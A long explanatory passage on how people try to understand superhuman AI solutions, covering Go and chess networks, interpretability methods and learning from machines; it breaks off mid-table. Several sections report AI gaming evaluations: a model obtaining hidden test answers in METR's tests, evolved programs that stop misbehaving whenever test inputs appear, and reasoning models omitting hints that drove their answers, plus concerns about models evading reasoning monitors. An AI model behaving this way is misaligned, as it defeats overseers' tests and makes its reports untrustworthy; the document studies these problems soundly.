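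A person needs very little instruction to avoid this trap, because anyone who knows that surrounded stones are captured can apply this to a ring as easily as to a straight line. Tseng and colleagues found that small changes to the ring or the stones inside it, which barely matter to a human, could defeat a version of KataGo that had learned to handle earlier rings. This suggests that KataGo uses something that gives the same answers as the general rule people learn about captured groups in the positions that usually arise, rather than the rule itself.

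That is a serious gap in its understanding, though it doesn't show that KataGo understands nothing. Its judgements are excellent in ordinary games, and human experts have blind spots too. KataGo's record is a good reason to take seriously a move that no professional would play, if the position resembles those it trained on. The record is much weaker evidence when an opponent has steered the game into an unusual position, and KataGo's own confidence doesn't help in judging the move there.

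### Cheating in tests of current models

Loopholes have become a practical problem for people who measure what language models can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

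METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, and on that basis it estimates the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate to over 270 hours.

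Counting every attempt in which the model cheated as a failure could underrate it, because it might also have been able to do the task honestly, but counting those attempts as successes credits it with work it didn't do. METR also tried discarding them, which left no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It thinks the model is not far ahead of its rivals, partly because of other test results that OpenAI supplied.

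Even the lowest figure depends on METR catching the cheating. A program that passes its tests gets the same score whether the model solved the problem or found the answer, so the evaluators had to check how the model got there. METR could read the model's written reasoning, which helps, but the model might leave out something that matters. METR also says that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

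### How to tell insight from fault

The simplest check is to repeat the run. If Deep Blue chose its rook move at random, it would probably have chosen differently if given the same position again. The Lovelace Test's second condition, which excludes fluke hardware errors, has the same purpose. But repetition only catches random errors. Feldt's simulator would have recorded zero force every time, and KataGo loses to the ring tactic in game after game.

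Testing a solution under different conditions catches more of these faults. Thompson learned what his circuit depended on by heating it, cooling it and moving it across the chip. Feldt's brakes would have failed at once in a simulator that could store larger numbers. But it is hard to know which conditions to change, since nobody would have thought to check whether a circuit relied on cells that weren't connected to it.

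The new conditions must also be undetectable to the solution. Charles Ofria once wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed it if it was faster than its parent, but the copying rate still rose eventually. Every test used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever those inputs appeared. Varying the inputs reduced the problem but didn't end it. He finally solved it by tracking the copying rate in the population itself.

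Another check is to use an opponent or a measure that played no part in training. Self-play had never revealed KataGo's weakness, but an adversary with a different aim found it. Move 37 passes this check fairly well, because KataGo, which DeepMind didn't build, also favours it. But KataGo learned in much the same way as AlphaGo, and several Go programs shared the weakness for rings, so agreement between such programs is weaker evidence than it looks. Outside tests can also miss faults for years. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before they did.

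Finally, someone can tell the designers exactly how the system got its result and ask whether they still accept it. Cully's team would accept the elbow-walking robot. Another evolutionary algorithm repaired a faulty sorting program by making it always return an empty list, which is never out of order, but nobody would accept that repair. Mathematicians face a similar question when a computer has checked a formal proof but the statement proved may not be quite the one they meant.

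This check requires at least a rough process explanation. It can't show whether a solution works, but it can show the designers that they left something out of their instructions. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists asked why his algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and his team asked why the physicists' model had allowed it. After the model was corrected, the next result broke a different law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

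## Looking inside the network for the reason

One of the most complete explanations of how a trained network reaches its answers concerns simple arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The sums wrap around like the hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 70 + 60 is 130, which leaves a remainder of 17.

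The researchers built no arithmetic into the network. They gave it each number only as an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input showed that 6 comes after 5. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually got nearly all the other pairs right too, so it must have learned more than a list of answers. They then worked out what it had learned.

### Addition by rotation

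A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. The network turned each number into an angle instead. For a whole number *k*, called a frequency, it does the following with inputs *a* and *b*:

1. It looks up the sine and cosine of 2π*ka*/113 and of 2π*kb*/113. This places each number at a point on a circle.
2. It combines them using the rule cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and the matching rule for sines. This gives the point for *a* + *b*. Going all the way round the circle changes nothing, so the network never has to subtract 113.
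3. For every possible answer *c*, it calculates cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113). This reaches its maximum of 1 only if *a* + *b* − *c* is zero or a multiple of 113, which makes *c* the right answer.
4. It adds up the results for several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

The network used five frequencies. The table shows what they contribute to three possible answers to 70 + 60, if all five count equally. (The real network gives them somewhat different weights.)

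| Frequency *k* | Answer 17 (correct) | Answer 18 | Answer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

With only the frequency 14, the network would score 25 almost as high as the right answer, 17. It needs several frequencies because 17 is the only number at which they all peak.

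A formula can fit a network's output even if the network does something else inside. The sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores for the possible answers, but Nanda and colleagues also tested it with causal interventions. In these tests, researchers change a network's internal activity and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the network did much worse. When they removed everything except the five, its loss, the quantity that training reduces, fell by 70%. Of the 512 units in the network's main layer, 433 each seemed to follow a simple formula at a single frequency. Replacing these units with their formulas left the network's accuracy unchanged.

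The explanation also showed that the network had learned its method gradually, though its answers alone might have suggested a sudden insight. It got its training examples right early on but did badly on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them suddenly jumped. Nanda and colleagues could measure how much the network relied on the five frequencies, and found that the rotation method had been developing since about the 1,400th pass, while the network still relied on memorised answers.

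People therefore have a process explanation in this case, and the trigonometry also shows why the answers are right. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the algorithm "clever", and nobody had built it into the network. It isn't H-creative, since mathematicians have long used rotations to represent remainders, but it was new to the network. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis to networks that learn other operations from group theory, the branch of mathematics that includes this kind of addition.

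But the explanation doesn't cover every network that can do these sums. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that small changes to a network's design or training could produce a different method, which they called the "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock" that Nanda's team had found. The Nanda team's analysis also took a lot of manual work, and they warn that larger networks solve harder tasks with more and larger mechanisms.

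### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's chess network produces a new set of 16,384 numbers at each of its 20 layers, and nobody has worked out what all of them do. Researchers can start with easier questions. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the field first asked whether a network encodes some property, then whether a component causes some behaviour, and then which algorithm connects the input to the behaviour.

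*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) mainly investigates whether the network encodes ideas that chess players already have. AlphaZero had learned only from self-play, so it could not have copied these ideas from human games. One of the researchers was Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion.

They used probes, simple models trained to read a given concept from a network's internal activity. To build a probe for king safety, they needed a program that gives any position a score for king safety. They took this and many other scores from the human-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, and wrote 116 further concepts themselves, covering such things as forks, pins and pawn structure. They then gave AlphaZero's network up to 100,000 positions from human games and recorded its activity at one layer. The probe predicts the score as

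*w* · *z* + *b*

where *z* is the list of 16,384 numbers, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. Training chooses the weights that best reproduce the scores, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. Such a simple model can do little chess analysis of its own, so if it predicts king safety well in new positions, the network has probably done most of the work. As a check, the team trained the same kind of probe on the raw board position.

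They repeated this for every layer and for versions of the network saved during a million training steps, which showed where and when each concept appeared. They graded probes that predicted a number on a scale from 0 (no better than always guessing the average) to 1 (a perfect prediction). Probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation scored very low early in training, began to improve after about 16,000 steps, and exceeded 0.75 at the tenth layer by 64,000 steps. Probes for many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps. The probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate became more accurate from layer to layer, so the network apparently computes something about the opponent's next move before any search begins.

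The researchers also used a handful of human concepts to predict the network's estimate of who would win. Material became important first, at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety and how freely the pieces could move became important from about 32,000. The best-fitting values for the pawn, knight and other pieces settled close to those in beginners' books.

Before Kramnik saw these results, he looked at samples of 100 games between earlier and later versions of AlphaZero. He thought that the version trained for 32,000 steps beat the one trained for 16,000 because it understood material better, and that the next improvement was mainly in king safety. This is roughly the order that the researchers found inside the network.

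Some of AlphaZero's chess preferences depend partly on chance. The team trained it four times from different random starting parameters. In two runs it came to favour one defence to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, and in the other two it favoured another, each time giving its favourite a probability of at least 85%. Kramnik and his co-authors see no major theoretical difference between the two defences. Someone who asks why AlphaZero prefers one of them may therefore not find a full explanation in the game itself. The results also support Bailey's suggestion that a second AlphaGo might not have learned to value move 37.

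### What probes can miss

A successful probe shows that information about a concept is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also have detected something that merely accompanies the concept. If endangered kings usually have open lines in front of them, a probe for king safety could succeed by detecting open lines. McGrath and colleagues explain why it is hard to rule this out by changing the position. Suppose a queen can't move because it is shielding its king from attack. Removing the opponent's chance to capture the queen would put the king in check, so two concepts would change at once. Researchers can change the network's activity instead, but this might put the network in a state that never occurs in real games.

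An unsuccessful probe doesn't prove that a concept is absent either. The network might spread the information over more numbers than the penalty lets the probe use, or store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. For example, the probe for piece imbalance did well in early layers and much worse in later ones. The network may have discarded this information after using it, or only encoded it differently.

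A larger problem with machine solutions that baffle experts is that researchers can only build a probe for a concept they can already define. AlphaZero plays better than any human, and the knowledge behind that advantage may not match anything in Stockfish's list. Researchers can occasionally learn where to look from a probe's mistakes. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 cases where the probe rated White's position far too highly, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation didn't need to account for such captures, because its search would play them out, but AlphaZero's network did need to. Nobody had set out to find this, although every chess player can understand it. Schut and colleagues later searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that had no human name.

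### Networks that look ahead

AlphaZero's search plays out possible lines of moves, but its network might also look ahead without the search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this on Leela Chess Zero, a publicly available program built on AlphaZero's design. They switched off the search and studied only the network, which has 109 million parameters and still plays at close to grandmaster strength. The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the board's 64 squares, which makes it easier to see what it is doing at each square.

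The researchers chose 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A player who only follows general rules would not want to give away the knight, so the network seems to need to consider the rook move to find the knight move.

A probe on Leela's network named the square of the player's second move with 92% accuracy before the player had made the first. The same kind of probe managed only 15% on a copy of the network with random parameters. This shows that the network contains the information, so Jenner and colleagues used interventions to find out whether it mattered:

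- They altered each puzzle slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that Leela's best move changed. They then copied the activity for a single square from the altered puzzle into the original. When they did this for the square of the second move, in a middle layer, it was enough on average to cut a 50% probability for the correct first move to about 13%. Most other squares mattered far less.
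- They found a component that often carries information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. They set the one number that links the two squares to zero, and in more than a tenth of the puzzles this would have cut a 50% probability to 18% or less. It had a much larger effect than setting the component's other 4,095 links to zero together.
- They found components that each follow the moves of one kind of piece. If the second move was a rook move, they stopped the rook components from passing on what the rook would do from its new square. In 60% of the longer puzzles, this reduced the chance of the correct first move by at least as much.

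The case for look-ahead is therefore much stronger than it would be with probes alone. But Jenner and colleagues call their findings "certainly not a full explanation". They chose puzzles where looking ahead was likely to help, most of which begin with a sacrifice, and followed only the best line of play.

Cruz (2025) studied the same network further in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, though the fourth seemed close to the limit of its look-ahead. The network also evaluates alternatives. When he disrupted the squares that one winning line depended on, it often switched to another. However, the component that Jenner and colleagues had found so important mattered mainly in certain kinds of puzzle, such as those where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. The network may have several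 ways of looking ahead, so an explanation of one move might not apply to another.

Researchers have got further with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to find plans inside a network that had learned the game without any built-in search, and changed its behaviour by changing those plans. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly worked out how a network of this kind makes its plans. Parts of its activity act as a map in which a high value on a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction, such as left. The network extends these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and puts negative values at obstacles.

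A similar network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the circling gave the network time for more computation before it made a push it couldn't undo, and that training rewarded this. An observer who saw only the moves might have thought they were pointless.

### Right inside, wrong outside

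In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) showed that finding a mechanism for good moves isn't enough to explain the move a network plays. They worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, stopping at a middle layer gave the winning move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, but the full network gave a different move.

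They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated Jenner's tests on them. The look-ahead worked much as usual. But the correct solution was a sacrifice in 87% of the puzzles, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. The team found that early and middle layers favoured attack, while later ones favoured safety. When they changed the activity in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

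After the change, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed in a general set of 10,000, but failed 129 it had previously solved. Puzzles also make the problem look worse than it is, because sacrifices work much more often in them than in ordinary games, where a preference for safety presumably wins more games than it loses. Sandmann and colleagues say they don't know exactly how the network produces this preference, but they showed that a network can find a brilliant move and not play it. Search usually corrects this, but it needs more time.

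### Whether anyone has explained a superhuman move

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest attempt to explain the process behind a single move. The researchers approximated every layer of a newer Leela network with thousands of small parts, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many respond to something a chess player can name, such as the squares a bishop can reach. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to one thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. There were two kinds of feature, which averaged 4.15 and 3.73, while the network's original units averaged 2.05. To trace a move, the researchers switched off features one at a time, kept those that changed the move's probability, and recorded how they affected one another.

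In the researchers' main example, White's queen can give checkmate in one move by capturing a pawn, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8% and slightly prefers a capture by a pawn. The researchers could follow how information about the supporting bishop reaches the queen's target square, and how the network takes account of a black rook that seems to defend that square. They attribute the low probability to the network giving too much weight to the defensive role of one of White's own pawns. But this explains a mistake in a position that a club player would solve at a glance, and it summarises the main influences without accounting for all of them.

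Nobody appears to have published a full process explanation of a superhuman move. One obstacle is that programs like Leela owe much of their strength to search. A move such as AlphaGo's 37th came from thousands of evaluations of different positions, so a full account would have to explain both what the network responded to in each position that mattered and how the search combined the results. DeepMind has not released AlphaGo's parameters, but researchers could start studying move 37 with KataGo, whose network rates the move as fairly likely before any search. They could switch off the network's features one by one to see which of them this rating depends on. This would explain KataGo's choice, but AlphaGo may have arrived at the move differently.

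### When a model describes its own reasoning

Asking a language model how it got an answer is easier than looking inside the network, but its explanation can be misleading. In Anthropic's example, a model added 36 and 59 along two paths at once, then described carrying the one. Anthropic's researchers suggested that the model had learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them. A model could likewise give a textbook account of a brilliant proof, however it had actually found the proof.

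Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning might be more trustworthy than an explanation given afterwards, because the text becomes part of the model's input and can influence the answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reports what actually determined the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models became less accurate because they chose (A) more often, but their reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern and often gave plausible arguments for the wrong option. In another test, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

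Anthropic's researchers ran a similar test in 2025 on newer models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

These experiments show that a model's written reasoning can omit a decisive influence on its answer. The reasoning may still help produce the answer, because a model can take a hint without writing anything down but may be unable to do a long calculation without intermediate steps. Another Anthropic team had tested in 2023 whether answers depend on written reasoning by cutting it short or inserting mistakes into it. The answers often changed on some tasks, but on others the text made little difference. So written reasoning is more likely to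 contribute to the answer when a problem is too hard for the model to solve in one go, as a new mathematical proof usually is.

### Less reasoning on the page

That advantage may be shrinking. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, warned of a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's written reasoning, compared with earlier models. Monitorability means that someone who reads the text can detect a certain kind of behaviour. It is less demanding than faithfulness, since a model could misdescribe how it adds numbers and still reveal that it plans to cheat on a test.

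OpenAI concedes in its safety overview for Astra that such models could evade its monitors, but adds that the evidence comes mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to try. The company found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and its tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI was testing its own product, but it had little to gain from reporting a decline, especially as several of its researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" safeguard, as Gizmodo points out.

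Some outside researchers worry more about Astra's design. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI used looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more of its work before it writes anything. The experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would copy the method and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps at all. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

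### Reading what a model could say

If models write down less of their reasoning, researchers will have to find more of it in the models' internal activity. In July 2026, Anthropic published a method for doing this, called the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and others. The lens estimates which words a pattern of activity makes the model more likely to produce later. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the researchers measure each pattern's effect on later output and average it over many contexts. This identifies concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it ever writes them.

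Unlike the chess probes, this method does not require researchers to choose a concept in advance, but it can only find concepts that correspond to words in the model's vocabulary. It also measures causal effects, because it is based on how much the output changes when the activity changes. The model seems able to use the patterns this method finds for many purposes. Once "France" is active, for example, the model can retrieve the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers blocked these patterns, the model still wrote fluently but lost much of its ability to reason in more complex ways.

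The method also leaves out everything the model does without these patterns, such as handling grammar and simple facts. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the human brain, which does most of its work without our noticing. A mathematician can report the thoughts that led her to a proof, but not why a promising idea occurred to her when it did. If a model's best ideas also come from processes that never reach the part it can report, the lens would show the ideas appearing without explaining where they came from.

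The comparison with brains has also drawn attention to the question of whether Claude is conscious. The paper borrows from global neuronal workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, and Anthropic invited comments from two neuroscientists associated with it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, note that the Anthropic report was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their queries. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an openly available model, concludes that the result doesn't show whether Claude has experiences. The lens can help to explain an answer in either case.

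### How much explanation people need

Some researchers think that complete explanations are the wrong goal. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of learned networks, told *Wired* in 2018 that it would be a disaster if regulators insisted that AI systems explain how they work. He argued that people can't explain most of what they do either, so regulators should judge a system by its performance in tests. Nanda, who had worked out in detail how the addition network operated, came to a more moderate view. In December 2025, he and his team at Google DeepMind wrote that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now preferred partial methods that they could check on practical tasks.

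Hinton's proposal works best if the tests resemble the situations in which people will use the system. For years, KataGo passed every test that Go players gave it, until an adversary found its weakness involving rings of stones. Understanding everything in KataGo's network may be impossible, but a partial explanation of how it judges captured groups might have revealed the problem earlier. Sandmann and colleagues' work on Leela supports Nanda's approach, since they improved the network's play in puzzles without knowing exactly how it produces its preference for safety. A complete process explanation would be most useful for predicting what the same network will do in an entirely new situation, which is also the hardest thing to test.

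### New words for machine concepts

Even a correct explanation may be useless if it relies on concepts that people don't have. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines have different concepts, so people will need new words for what machines have learned. They think a new word should be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to be informative. For a chess player, "feature 14,502 is active" is too detailed to be much use, and "the position is good" is too vague.

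Chess and Go players already name complicated patterns so that they can discuss them, as with "fortress" in chess and "shoulder hit" in Go. Sadler and Regan also named recurring themes in AlphaZero's games. These names come from patterns that people notice on the board, but Hewitt and colleagues want words that also match something inside the machine.

As a demonstration, they introduced one new word that controls how long a language model's answers are and another that makes its answers more varied. Both worked, which shows that a person can teach a machine a new word. But people already understand length and variety, so the experiments leave open whether a machine can teach a new word to a person. In a follow-up, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to define such words in plain English, then tested each definition by substituting it for the new word and checking whether the model behaved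 the same way. Some definitions passed even though they contained words that seemed to people unrelated to the concept. A definition like that would help someone control the model but not understand what it had learned.

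## Whether people can learn what the machine knows

Donald Michie, a British computer scientist, thought machines should find strategies that people could understand as well as use. In a 1983 report for the European Commission, he and the chess master Danny Kopec warned of a "mismatch between machine representations and human concepts". They were thinking of machines that help run factories and power stations, where an operator may have to take over quickly.

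Michie called the range of strategies that people can follow the "human window". To fall within it, a strategy must require only modest amounts of both memory and calculation. An endgame tablebase needs almost no calculation but far more memory than anyone has. A program that searches millions of positions a second may need little memory, but nobody could do its calculations.

In 1988, Michie set three standards for machine learning. A system meets the weak standard if its performance improves with data. It meets the strong standard if it can also state what it has learned in explicit symbols. It meets the "ultra-strong" standard if people who study that statement get better at the task without the machine's help. AlphaZero meets only the weak standard. The ultra-strong standard in effect tests for a transferable principle, and researchers can apply it only by running trials on people.

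### Perfect moves without reasons

In the mid-1980s, A. J. Roycroft, a British authority on composed chess endings, tried to master the ending of two bishops against a knight with the help of Ken Thompson's database. The database could give him the best move in any position, but not the reason for it. He called his account of the attempt "Expert against Oracle".

Roycroft doesn't seem to have learned to win reliably, even though he was an expert, he had plenty of time, and every answer was certainly right. A list of best moves doesn't show which features of a position matter, so a learner has to guess at a rule, try it on other positions, and guess again when it fails. John Nunn later divided the bishops' win into stages, so it did have a structure that people could learn. But one man's difficulty with one ending can't show how often perfect examples are enough, especially as Walter Browne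 had learned a good deal from Thompson's table for queen against rook.

### Rules that help and rules that harm

Stephen Muggleton, a former student of Michie's, took up the ultra-strong standard about thirty years later. His group used programs that learn rules from examples and known facts and express them in logic that people can read. For example, a program given a family tree might learn that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of one of Y's parents.

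In a 2018 paper, Muggleton and his colleagues reported that participants couldn't work out one such concept from examples, which were all Roycroft had, but could apply it correctly when given the program's definition. So some ideas are hard for people to discover but easy to use, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from machines.

A readable rule can also make people perform worse. In 2021, Lun Ai, Muggleton and others published trials with simple two-person games, including a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Some participants taught themselves, while others also saw rules that a program had learned. The rules improved people's play only if the rules fell within what the researchers call a cognitive window, which limits how complicated a rule can be to take in and how much work it can take to apply. People shown rules that exceeded these limits played significantly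 worse than those who had taught themselves.

This could happen even in noughts and crosses. A player can remember "make two threats at once", but a rule for a longer win has to cover each possible reply and what to do after it, and a person who tries to follow it may lose track and neglect the board. In a 2023 study, the group also found that people understood sorting methods better when they learned simpler ideas first.

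These trials had comparison groups, which few studies of superhuman play have. But the researchers completely understood the tasks before they started. Nobody understood AlphaZero's chess that well, so anyone who wanted to teach it first had to find ideas in it that could be taught.

### Searching for concepts that people lack

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) divides knowledge into what humans have, *H*, and what machines have, *M*. The overlap, *M*∩*H*, contains ideas such as king safety, which researchers had already found in AlphaZero with probes. *H*−*M* is what only people know. Schut and colleagues wanted to find knowledge that only machines have, *M*−*H*, and they give move 37 as an example. Teaching a piece of this knowledge to a person would move it into the overlap.

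The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge. They search the network's internal activity for concept vectors, which are directions that they each take to represent one concept. People label positions to train a probe, but nobody could do that for an unknown concept, so the researchers used AlphaZero's own choices instead.

The researchers began with two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training. The stronger was 75 points ahead on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, so it would score about 61% against the other. They picked out positions where the two versions preferred different moves, hoping that these would involve something the program had learned late. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since it might have chosen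 between those arbitrarily.

They then looked for the vector *v* that solves this problem:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the network's activity *t* moves into the chosen line, and *z*ₜ⁻ is its activity at the same point in a rejected line. The product *v* · *z* measures how strongly the concept is present. The concept must therefore be at least as strong all along the chosen line as along the rejected one. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality points the other way. The L1 norm, ‖*v*‖₁, is the sum of the sizes of all the numbers in *v*, and minimising it pushes most of them to exactly zero. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as printed, so a working version has to demand some minimum gap.)

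For example, suppose the network had only three units and the researchers compared the lines at two steps, with a minimum gap of 1. The units' activity in the chosen line differs from that in the rejected line by 2, 0 and −1 at the first step, and by 2, 3 and 1 at the second. The smallest vector that works is (0.5, 0, 0), which gives a gap of exactly 1 both times. It puts no weight on the second unit, which didn't differ between the lines at the first step, or on the third, whose difference changed sign. The real problem has thousands of units. Schut and colleagues also added rejected lines that branched off from the chosen line a move or more later, each of which rules out some vectors that fitted by accident.

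To decide where in the network to look, they recorded its activity for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games, then counted the independent directions each set of activity covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In layer 23, which helps to choose the move, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The researchers take this as evidence that AlphaZero has knowledge people lack. The evidence is weak on its own, because a difference of 3 to 5% could also arise if AlphaZero reaches stranger positions, but it gave them a reason to concentrate on those two layers.

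### Two filters

This method produces many vectors, and some will fit only one position. The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. The researchers find other positions where the same vector separates the chosen line from a rejected one, and call these the concept's prototypes. The student is the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agrees with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They train the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes, and test it on others. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

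Any student might improve by copying a stronger player, so Schut and colleagues also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Those students improved much less. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the other students did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

The second filter tests for novelty. The researchers try to rebuild each vector from the main directions in the human games, and again from the same number of main directions in AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

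min ‖*v* − Σ*β*ᵢ*u*ᵢʰ‖² − min ‖*v* − Σ*γ*ᵢ*u*ᵢᵃ‖²

The *u*ᵢʰ are directions from human games, the *u*ᵢᵃ are from AlphaZero's, and *β*ᵢ and *γ*ᵢ are the best-fitting weights. A concept passes if AlphaZero's directions rebuild it better than the human ones do, no matter how many directions the researchers allow. This filter removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

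A high score means that a pattern fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, as both are represented in AlphaZero's network. It doesn't prove that no human has had the idea, since grandmasters might understand a plan but rarely get a chance to use it.

### The queen move to c1

In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's exposed king on f8, on the right-hand side of the board. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook and try to break through there. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the grandmaster who saw this position also chose that capture. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 to regroup White's pieces on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to prepare, but according to AlphaZero it is the only plan that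 keeps White's advantage.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it. The label is hardly a transferable principle, because it doesn't specify when to shift play to the other side of the board. A club player who followed it would abandon many winning attacks.

People can explain some other machine solutions much better. In an opening position, a grandmaster moved his bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where it provoked Black's pawn to advance to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, so the seemingly wasted move has a purpose. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and continue developing with the better position. If the pawn were still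 on h7, White would be losing after the same sacrifice. A player can check this explanation on the board.

In another prototype of the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move and later pushes a pawn from in front of its own king. The researchers concede that it may not be clear what the two positions have in common. They compared the concept with named concepts and found connections with gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these are so common in chess that they barely help identify it. People could therefore explain each solution but could not state the concept that AlphaZero's network supposedly applied in both.

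### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues hoped that very strong players could learn the concepts from examples anyway. The 2023 version names the four grandmasters who took part as Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh. Each worked on three or four concepts, different for each player, in three phases:

1. The player solved four puzzles per concept, without help.
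2. The player saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play.
3. The player solved four new puzzles per concept.

The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases and never told players which puzzles belonged together. They counted a solution as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's. The journal published these scores without matching them to players' names.

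| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
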